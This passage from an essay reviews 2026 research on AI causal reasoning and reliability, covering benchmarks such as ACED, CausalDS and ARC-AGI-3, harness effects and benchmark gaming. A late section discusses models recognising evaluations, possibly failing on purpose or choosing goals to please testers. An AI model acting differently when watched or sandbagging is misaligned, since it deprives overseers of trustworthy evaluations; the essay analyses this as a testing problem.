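One of their smaller tests, however, gives some evidence that models do more than recite. They replaced the letters with invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and GPT-4 answered all six questions of this type correctly, while GPT-3 got none right. Because the words were invented, GPT-4 can't have been repeating facts about them. It could have learned the general pattern from other texts, but applying a general pattern to a new case is a large part of what we mean by reasoning. Still, six short logic puzzles are not much evidence.

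Astorga and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained models on simulated systems whose variables had meaningless four-letter names, so there were no real causal facts to memorise. The models then also did better on causal questions about medicine, which the training had not covered, so they must have learned something about how to reason about cause and effect. Astorga and colleagues still describe causal reasoning as a weakness of language models.

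There is also evidence that models trained on sequences of symbols can form an internal model of whatever produced them. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a small language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represented the positions of the pieces internally. When the researchers altered this representation, its predictions changed to match the new position, even for positions outside its training data. A model that had only memorised sequences of moves would not behave like this, although Othello is much simpler than the world.

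### Interventions recorded in text

Under the causal hierarchy theorem, drawing conclusions about interventions requires causal assumptions as well as observations. Text is full of such assumptions, so a model might learn about interventions from it even though reading is a kind of observation. Zečević and colleagues identify this "loop hole".

Text also records many interventions. Reports of clinical trials describe what happened when researchers gave patients a drug. Repair forums contain messages such as "I replaced the fuse and the light came back on", and the history of a computer program shows which changes fixed which bugs. A model trained on this material learns from people's actions as well as from passive observations.

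People also get most of their causal knowledge secondhand. Few people who know that smoking causes cancer have done the research, but if they could use this knowledge to give sensible advice about a new kind of cigarette, we wouldn't say they were just repeating what they had been told. So where a system got a causal belief seems to matter less than whether it can apply that belief to cases nobody has described.

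Text is still a biased record. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reports that GPT models tend to infer causes where there are none. This may be because writers often say that one event led to another, but rarely say that two events were unrelated. People are probably also more likely to write about a repair that worked than about one that made no difference. A model trained on such text could learn these biases.

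### Agents that do their own experiments

The limits on learning from passive observation don't apply to an AI agent that can act, because it can see the effects of its actions instead of relying on what other people have written. For example, a coding agent intervenes when it changes one line of a program, and it sees the result when it runs the tests again. Pearl accepted in 2018 that planning systems learn about interventions by acting, much as children do by playing.

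Even an agent that can act can confound its own experiments. Suppose an agent runs an online shop and lowers the price of boots whenever sales are slow. In its records, low prices will go with poor sales, and it might conclude that discounts put customers off. To find out how discounts affect sales, it would have to change prices for reasons unrelated to demand, for example by tossing a coin each morning. It needs some causal understanding to know that it should do this.

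Many experiments are also too slow, expensive or dangerous to run. An agent can test a thousand versions of a program in an afternoon, but it can't ban cigarettes in one country to see what happens, or give patients a drug that may kill them. It then has to combine the results of other people's experiments with assumptions about how the world works, as human experts do. Experiments can't settle counterfactual questions about particular cases either, such as whether a patient who died would have lived with a different treatment.

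## How reliably current systems make causal decisions under uncertainty

A hospital's AI system might recommend the right treatment for kidney stones, then the wrong one when a doctor rewords the question. The system would be able to reason about cause and effect, but not reliably. A reliable system gives the correct answer each time it is asked, however the question is worded, in both familiar and unfamiliar settings.

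In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and customer service. They ran each task five times and reworded it in five ways. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Most models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, but many did worse after harmless changes of wording.

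Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of a system's outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This is 0 for a system that succeeds half the time and 1 for a system that always succeeds or always fails, so consistency is only useful in a system that is usually right.

### Succeeding every time

A stricter measure is pass^k, the share of tasks that a system solves in every one of k attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) credits it to τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024. If a system has a 90% chance of solving a task on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while its chance of succeeding at least once is almost 100%. Such a system is useful to someone who needs only one good idea, but not to a hospital that needs it to succeed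 every time.

Researchers usually estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. If a system succeeds in c out of n attempts at a task, *WRIT* (2026) divides the number of ways to choose k of the c successes by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. With three successes in four attempts and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 50%. The final score is the average over all tasks.

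The 43% figure assumes that every task is equally hard for the system. If the system instead solved nine-tenths of the tasks every time and never solved the rest, its pass^8 would be 90%. Real systems fall in between. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of attempts and solved 47% of the tasks all 20 times. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved only about 0.002% of them all 20 times. Astra was therefore quite dependable on nearly half of the tasks. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time.

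These tasks mostly involve following procedures, so they don't show how well a system handles cause and effect, which also requires deciding what evidence is needed.

### The value of an experiment

Suppose an online shop is losing money because customers keep returning one style of boot. An agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the size guide is wrong and a 40% chance that the supplier is making the boots badly. It can afford to fix only one. Fixing the real cause would save $10,000, and fixing the other would save nothing.

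Without more evidence, the agent should correct the size guide, which saves 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,000 on average. If it could first run a test that always identified the cause, it would save $10,000. The test is therefore worth up to $4,000.

Most tests are sometimes wrong. If the test identifies the cause correctly 80% of the time, whichever cause is real, the agent should follow the result and will save $8,000 on average. That is $2,000 more than it would save without the test, so that is the most the test is worth. A test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a result indicating the supplier would only make the two explanations equally likely (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6 × 0.4), which gives the agent no reason to change its plan.

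An experiment is valuable only if its result could change the decision. An agent with a limited budget should therefore avoid experiments that could only confirm what it would have done anyway, even if they are easy to run and interpret.

### ACED: repairing a system with a hidden cause

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October, tests whether agents can choose such experiments and act on them. In its main part, each task is a simulated "world", such as a greenhouse or data centre, whose output has dropped. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and measure 26 signals. Some controls affect the cause of the problem, some only relieve the symptoms, and others do nothing or make things worse.

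The agent can run up to 15 experiments. In each one, it either measures 400 units as they currently run or sets any combination of controls on a new batch of 400. It can also write code to analyse the data. It then recommends a fix and explains the cause.

In one greenhouse, irrigation runs about 12 times a day, but the best rate is 25.6. This causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves and reduces the yield. Soil moisture is also correlated with the yield, but only because both depend on when the crop was planted. Correcting the irrigation raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

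The names and ranges are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random, so knowing about real greenhouses doesn't help. This makes the benchmark a good test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings. It also prevents models from using their background knowledge, which is one of their main strengths and which a human engineer would normally use to narrow the search.

A simulator that contains the true causal model works out what the recommended fix would do:

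share of the possible gain = (result of the fix − result of doing nothing) ÷ (result of the best fix − result of doing nothing)

Harmful fixes score 0, and a fix has to score at least 0.9 to pass. If yield were the only objective in the greenhouse, the fix would have to raise it to about 1,005. In a separate check of its causal account, the agent has to name a signal that reveals the hidden cause, identify the misleading correlations, and say in which direction each relevant control works. A world counts as accepted only if the agent passes both checks.

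There are nine causal structures, and in each one, a different fix that someone might choose from correlations alone would fail. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which the recommended fix worked, whether or not the explanation was right.

| Structure | Why it is misleading | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal moves with output without affecting it | 53 | 61 | 61 |
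| Selection | The records leave out some units | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The records suggest moving a control the wrong way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Instrument only | Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| Surrogate trap | A control improves the reported output but not the real objective | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | Too little and too much both fail | 37 | 72 | 61 |
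| Competing causes | Two separate faults each explain part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another, and there is a second fault | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Opus attempted all 540 worlds once, while the GPT models attempted a set of 54 three times each. Each GPT figure covers 18 attempts, so 6% is one success.

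GPT-6 Astra was accepted in 43% of the 54 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model stayed below 4%. Chen and colleagues didn't test Claude Fable 5.1 or the models released since October, so newer systems may well do better.

Sol was also unreliable from one run to the next. In three runs on the same worlds, it was accepted in 43%, 22% and 31% of them. Judged on the first run alone, it would have seemed as good as Astra.

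Almost every attempt failed when a world had two separate faults, and agents rarely recommended fixes for both. Three times, Opus found exactly the right policy for treating one subgroup differently from another but missed the other fault. The scoring makes these failures look somewhat worse than they are. If two faults each caused half of the loss, an agent that repaired one of them would recover 50% of the possible gain and still fail, even though the repair would be useful to a factory.

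### When somebody else poses the question

ACED's other part gives agents specific causal questions about hidden networks of 10 to 30 variables. The easier questions include whether one variable affects another. On these, nine of 17 models reached at least 96% with at least one of the agent designs that Chen and colleagues tried. On the harder questions, agents must find all the causes of something, or an action that helps most people without harming a protected group. Opus scored 94% on these and Gemini 90%, using designs that divided the work into stages.

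The models ranked very differently in the two parts. Gemini was near the top at answering specific questions but near the bottom at repairing systems. One reason is that the question specifies what to compare, so the agent doesn't have to choose among 25 controls. The variables in the question part also take only a few named values, so the agent doesn't have to find an exact dose. Gemini tested a relevant control in the right direction in 54% of the repair worlds but tried a working fix in only 6%, which suggests that it had the most trouble with doses and combinations.

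Unlike Opus, GPT-6 Astra did worse with the staged design. On the harder questions, it scored 41% with that design and 77% with one that let it write code in a single loop. It had scored 45% on a slightly larger set of questions when it had to guess without any data. Astra can clearly learn from experiments in the repair worlds, so its low score with the staged design probably has more to do with the format than with causal reasoning.

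The format gave agents only four turns, compared with 32 for a repair. The program that interpreted requests also rejected about 21% of those from agents that didn't use Claude models, compared with 6% from agents that did, and each rejection used up a turn. When Chen and colleagues limited the amount of data instead of the number of turns, single-loop agents made better decisions with eight of the nine models tested. The rejections don't fully explain the ranking, since Gemini did well despite them.

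### Where the repairs went wrong

Because the simulator can compute the result of every experiment, Chen and colleagues could trace how far each repair got. The table shows the percentage of worlds in which a model reached each stage in its first run.

| Model | Tested a relevant control alone | Tested it in the right direction | Tried a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
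|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Astra seems to have the basic idea of an intervention. It nearly always changed a relevant control in the right direction while leaving the others alone, as a sensible experimenter would. Its unsuccessful answers usually left out a second control or used the wrong dose. These failures look like incomplete search, although causal reasoning should help with search too. If an agent corrects one fault and output is still well below normal, it has good reason to suspect another.

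The evidence of a problem with causal reasoning itself is stronger for Opus. It often failed to test controls in the right direction, perhaps because correlations in the records pointed the wrong way. It also correctly explained fewer than half of its working fixes.

Poor record-keeping accounts for some failures. In the standard test, an agent sees only the result of its last action and its own notes from the previous turn, though it can use code to look up earlier data. When Chen and colleagues supplied the full history instead, Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, and that of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, from 4% to 19%. Opus found more working fixes but was hardly any better at explaining them, and Sol didn't improve. These changes are similar in size to the differences between Sol's repeated runs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

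Doubling the budget from 15 experiments to 30 also helped. Opus was accepted in 30% of worlds, up from 17%, but it still failed in most of them. Nobody tested whether the full history and a bigger budget together would be enough.

Chen and colleagues caution that the traces can't separate failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search. The evidence suggests that the leading GPT models fail mainly at search, and that record-keeping is also an important problem for Astra. The weaker models have problems at every stage.

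### Comparisons with simple procedures

A high repair score isn't strong evidence of causal understanding. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that ranks the controls by their correlation with output, tests the top three in both directions and then adjusts the dose. It found a working fix in 51% of the 54 worlds, while Astra averaged 53%. The program had the advantage of keeping all the data and not having to express its requests in words. But it couldn't explain the causes well, and it never fixed a world with competing causes or a hidden subtype. Those worlds and the check on explanations therefore test reasoning better than the overall fix rate does.

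*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) also compared agents with a conventional algorithm. The task was to work out which of four to seven variables directly affect which others, using a small sample of data and a few interventions. Scores combine the share of proposed links that were right with the share of true links that were found. The algorithm, which used a simple rule to choose interventions, scored 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32%, GPT-5.4 scored 23%, and random guessing scored 24%.

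The algorithm proposed few links, and about two-thirds of them were right. The models were right only about a third of the time. The conditions suited the algorithm, because all relationships were linear and there were no hidden confounders. Still, GPT-5.4 could have run much the same analysis in its reasoning or with the statistical tools provided in some tests, but the tools didn't help.

### Correct predictions from a wrong model

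An agent can also predict correctly without knowing what causes what. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places agents in a simulated laboratory where hidden equations determine the properties of crystals. An agent studies earlier measurements, adjusts the properties of one crystal, and predicts the frequency of another. It also has to state which properties affect which others, so the researchers can score its causal model separately from its prediction.

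With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time but scored 0.47 out of 1 for its causal links. When it could combine measurements with experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, but its score for the links rose to 0.80. An evaluator who looked only at predictions would have preferred the agent with the worse causal model. That agent would be more likely to fail if somebody changed how the laboratory worked.

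Budget was less of a problem here than in ACED. Successful and unsuccessful agents alike left about half of their experiments unused. The unsuccessful ones typically settled on a theory that contradicted data they had already collected. When Yang and colleagues made the smaller GPT-5 mini check its theory against its data before answering, its accuracy on four-variable problems rose from 48% to 60%, so it evidently had some ability it wasn't using. Both models are now old, and newer ones may check their work without a reminder.

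### Questions that the data can't answer

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave twelve agents stories and data from invented causal systems and asked them to analyse the effects. The data could not support an answer to some of the questions, and the agents had to recognise this and decline to answer.

In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and researchers want to know how irrigation affects soil erosion. Farmers also consider how easily their soil drains, which affects erosion but isn't recorded in the data. The subsidy provides some evidence because it changes irrigation for a reason unrelated to the soil. But the farms that irrigate only because of the subsidy may differ from the others, so without further assumptions the data can't give the average effect for all farms. Leban and colleagues found that agents often claimed to have an answer in cases like this.

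The main exam had 100 tasks, including 34 with a right-or-wrong answer. Leban and colleagues ran it three times.

| Model | Average correct | Correct at least once | Correct all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 88% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 79% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 79% | 41% |

Fable's scores are lower partly because its provider's safety system refused some of the tasks. Most models did well on the questions that had answers. Opus 4.8 got all of these right, but was right on only about 60% of the questions where it should have abstained. Astra scored 96% on both groups.

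This is good evidence that at least one model can reliably tell when data support a causal conclusion, although there were few tasks. In a further test with ten attempts per task, Astra's success on right-or-wrong questions hardly depended on how many attempts it had. Two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6, were much more likely to succeed at least once than to succeed every time.

Astra was less good at judging how precise its own estimates were. Agents had to give ranges that should contain the true effect 95% of the time, and none did so reliably. In about three-quarters of the misses, the range had roughly the right centre but was too narrow. On a harder exam with very noisy measurements, this weakness put Astra fourth, although it still had the best record on right-or-wrong questions. Overconfident estimates can lead to bad decisions; an agent that is too sure of a drug's benefit,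 for example, may decide against another trial.

### Long chains of what-ifs

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactual reasoning with 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. These questions have no single right answer, so an AI judge scored the explanations. It broke each answer into claims and checked whether the text properly supported the causal links between them. It also graded the answer against a list of points that a good explanation should cover.

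GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The most common fault in weak answers was a missing step between cause and effect. Another common fault was abandoning the premise and assuming real-world conditions instead, which happened in about 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the other models'.

The scores given by the judge, GPT-5.4, agreed fairly well with human graders' scores, and a judge from another company ranked the models in the same order. But the scores may understate the models' ability, because the grading required things that weren't part of the questions. One question was what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. GPT-5.4 gave an answer 3 out of 10 on one criterion because it didn't explain what earlier change could have made this possible. A reader could fairly take it as given that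 women flew in combat. The study is better evidence of how the models' explanations go wrong than of how far the models fall short of good reasoning.

### How people compare

ACED, CausaLab and CausalDS don't report how well people do on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues used people to check the scoring but not to answer the questions. It is therefore unclear whether an ordinary engineer would score above or below 43% on ACED.

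Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, did make a direct comparison, using a much simpler task. The player has four objects, some of which switch on a machine, and tries different combinations to find out which objects matter and whether any one of them is enough or all of them have to be present. The player starts with 32 possible explanations. Samiei and colleagues measure the information from a test as log₂(explanations before ÷ explanations after), so a test that leaves 16 of the 32 provides one bit.

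| Player | Solved when any one was enough | Solved when all were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

The second kind of rule is harder because the machine stays off until the player has found every object that matters. GPT-5 solved it more often than the adults did, and its successful attempts took about as many tests as theirs. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the best people did better than the models, but they defined the best people as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

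When all the objects were needed, 69% of people who chose and ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. An evaluation that provides the evidence may therefore miss part of what makes a good causal reasoner.

GPT-5 came out in 2025, so models had reached the level of ordinary adults on this small problem well before the systems of late 2026. This result doesn't show how models and people would compare on a problem with 25 controls, noisy data and two separate faults. People might also miss the second fault, but nobody has yet tested them on ACED's worlds.

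## Why it is hard to test whether a system qualifies

ARC-AGI-3 is one of the few difficult tests for AI agents that comes with a large study of how well people do on it. ARC Prize released it in March 2026 to test together the abilities to explore an unfamiliar environment, model how it works, work out what to aim for, and plan how to get there. The best models scored under 1% at first. Eight months later one scored 100%, but ARC Prize had warned from the start that a full score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI.

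### The games and the human baseline

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small video games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a key or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and what counts as winning. In one game, the player has to copy a pattern using one key that turns a container and another that dips it in paint. The games contain no words or numbers, and the designers avoided conventions such as green meaning "go". Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

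ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes.

A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

- a is the number of actions the system took to complete the level. Thinking doesn't count as an action. A level it doesn't complete scores 0.
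- h is the human baseline. ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by how many actions they took, and uses the figure for the person in the middle.

ARC Prize caps the score for a level at slightly over 100%, so one lucky shortcut can't make up for many failures. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. When there are two middle results, ARC Prize uses the slower one, so the baseline is 40. A system that takes 80 actions scores (40 ÷ 80)² = 25%. The six people who gave up don't affect the baseline. If ARC Prize scored all ten people by the same formula, they would average about 40%.

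The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least one person solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. On the forum LessWrong, momom2 objects that this choice guarantees a high human score, while squaring the ratio penalizes any system that falls below it. The first half of the objection is fair, since OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

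The very low scores of March 2026 came from models failing to finish levels, so the second half doesn't explain them. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes earns at least (1/5)² = 4%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.5%. It would have got this score if it had matched the baseline's efficiency on the first level of about one game in 13 and completed no other levels. A gentler formula would hardly have raised the models' scores.

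### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score for each model without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% score with a "provider adapter", a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The model scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard harness.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
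| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable's 97.7% score is from ARC Prize's list. It presumably also comes from an adapter, since it is well above Fable's standard score.

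When OpenAI released Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage did this too. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a gain of 54.9 points in two months. The harness can also change which model scores higher. Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it slightly with an adapter.

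### What the harnesses changed

OpenAI noticed the effect in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on these games than on commercial games such as Pokémon. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames two features of the standard harness:

- It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.
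- Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. The model then lost its early moves as well.

OpenAI changed both by keeping the reasoning and using "compaction", which means summarising a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

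According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September it was reporting results with both the standard harness and the adapter. The standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward, while the adapter preserves reasoning that nobody outside the company can read. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort.

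Astra's notes were still impressive. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for each game. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", recorded how to adjust two coloured mechanisms and in what order.

ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to win with only such notes. That is reasonable to test, but the people ARC Prize tested didn't lose their unrecorded thoughts after each move. An able person who did would probably find the games much harder. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a system's learning with a person's. The standard harness measures only how well a model can play while relying on its own notes.

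### The model and the software around it

The provider adapter contains no information about the games, and any developer can use the same features for other work. Some harnesses are much more specialised. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built one after seeing three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

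ARC Prize also built a harness containing as much human knowledge as possible, which scores 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Another harness scores 100% by replaying human solutions. It has no intelligence, so its score reflects only the people whose moves it copies.

Hardly anyone uses a bare model, so these cases don't show that only the model should count. The software around it should count too if it helps with tasks its designers didn't have in mind. The Duke harness partly failed this test, while context management like OpenAI's is also part of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. An evaluator can check this by finalizing the harness before choosing the tasks.

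Companies also choose which results to publish. TNW reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.99%. Five other figures in the announcement changed after publication. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University call repeating evaluations under different conditions until the score improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offers the more innocent explanation that settings and grading are often still changing just before a launch. The choice of result made little difference for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 once it had the adapter, since its scores at six levels of reasoning effort ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%.

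### Training on similar tasks

Keeping test questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar questions. The two earlier ARC benchmarks used puzzles in which the player infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Developers can have a model invent and solve more puzzles of this kind, check its answers by computer and train it on the reasoning that succeeded. With enough practice puzzles, the secret ones will no longer be very new to the model.

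ARC Prize suspects that this happened, intentionally or not. It gave grids of numbers to Google's Gemini 3 without mentioning the benchmark or which colour each number represented. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", matching the colour code in ARC puzzles. The model must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. This doesn't show that it had seen the secret puzzles, or that it couldn't have solved them otherwise.

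The same problem is clearer with a much smaller system. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 10.3% on ARC Prize's own leaderboard. The two leaderboards may use different puzzles, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the smaller model is clearly not the more general of the two.

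For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different rules. They also tried to check that each game was new. If one program that solved two games was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

These precautions make copying harder, but people can still engineer a system for the format. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that used an open-weight model on a single graphics processor, without internet access. It tested theories about each game with short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many design and training choices working together. The agent did learn each new game from its own experiments,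 but some of the credit for its score belongs to the people who designed a good way of learning such games.

Success on unrelated tasks is the best evidence that training on tasks similar to the test hasn't inflated a score. OpenAI says Sol beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is useful evidence of learning outside ARC's format, although people had written about the original Slay the Spire for years, so Sol already had some relevant knowledge.

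### Whether a score measures the ability it is named after

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A mathematics exam written in difficult English, for example, has poor construct validity for students still learning the language, because they may fail even if they are good at mathematics.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions by acting on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The theory happened to work on that level, but the second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept applying its theory and never recovered. Someone who saw only the first result would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned the game.

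The scoring partly corrects for this by giving the first level little weight. GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem, because its low score on the standard harness understated its ability to learn, which appeared when it could remember its own reasoning. A test result can therefore overstate or understate what a system can do.

The names of the abilities also promise more than the games test. All three markers have something to do with ARC-AGI-3, but the connection is limited in each case:

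- ARC Prize describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning. A person usually spends only minutes on a game, so the benchmark can't show whether a system would remember anything a month later.
- The paper lists "goal-setting" as one of the four abilities, but players only have to infer a goal, not choose one.
- Players do have to learn what their actions cause. But the rules are deterministic, so a single clean observation can settle what an action does in a given situation. In a hospital or factory, the same action may have different results.

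One way to check construct validity is to compare two tests of the same ability. Like ARC-AGI-3, ACED, the benchmark of broken greenhouses and data centres, requires an agent to experiment in an unfamiliar system. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but repaired and correctly explained only 43% of ACED's worlds. The scores needn't match, because ACED has noisy data, a limit of 15 experiments and a different harness. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat a full score on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence of causal reasoning in general.

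Astra improved less on broader tests than on ARC-AGI-3. TNW reports that at launch it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The model it replaced had the same index score, although Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard harness was eight times as high. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had gained 5 points on the index, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still placed it behind Claude Fable 5.2. These results suggest that Astra's improvement was uneven, but they don't prove that it was narrow, because an index could miss real progress if its tasks don't require much learning.

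Efficiency also depends on what one counts. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. But its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. A system that needs little experience but a lot of computation has the kind of efficiency that matters when mistakes are serious, as in medicine, but it would be much less attractive for routine office work.

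### What a full score does and doesn't prove

The psychologists' idea helps explain why ARC Prize treats success and failure differently. When ARC Prize released its data on human players in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." But it doesn't accept a full score as proof of AGI.

As with Legg's minimal AGI, failing an ordinary task counts against a system, but passing it removes only one objection. Toby Walsh, quoted by Information Age, similarly describes the benchmark as a test of "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which are only part of human intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

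But the harness results also weaken the argument from failure. In July, someone could have taken Sol's 7.8% as proof that it couldn't learn new games, when much of the problem was that it kept losing its earlier reasoning. A failure is strong evidence against AGI only after testers have ruled out explanations like this.

### Models that recognise a test

A system may also do better or worse because it recognises, or thinks it recognises, the kind of test it is taking. Gemini 3's use of the colour code suggests that it could identify an ARC puzzle from its format alone. GPT-5.5, however, mistook one of the ARC-AGI-3 games for Breakout, an old game in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its actions on that theory.

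A system that can tell it is being tested is a more serious problem when testers want to know what it would normally do than when they want to know whether it can solve a puzzle. Detecting the test doesn't by itself let a model solve the puzzle, though the model could fail on purpose. But suppose testers give the online shop's agent a free week to see which goals it chooses. If the agent detects the evaluation, it may choose goals that it expects the testers to like. Its choices would then show that it can recognise a good goal, but not that it would pursue one when it isn't being tested.

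Reliability is hard to test for the same reason, because a system might check its work more carefully when it suspects a test. ARC-AGI-3 can't reveal much about this, since its standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win. Testers could tell some copies of a system that they are being tested, tell others nothing, and compare the results. This would measure the effect of being told, but the uninformed copies might still guess that they are being tested. Testers could avoid this problem by using records of ordinary use, but then they couldn't control which tasks the system faces.

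### Tasks without an answer key

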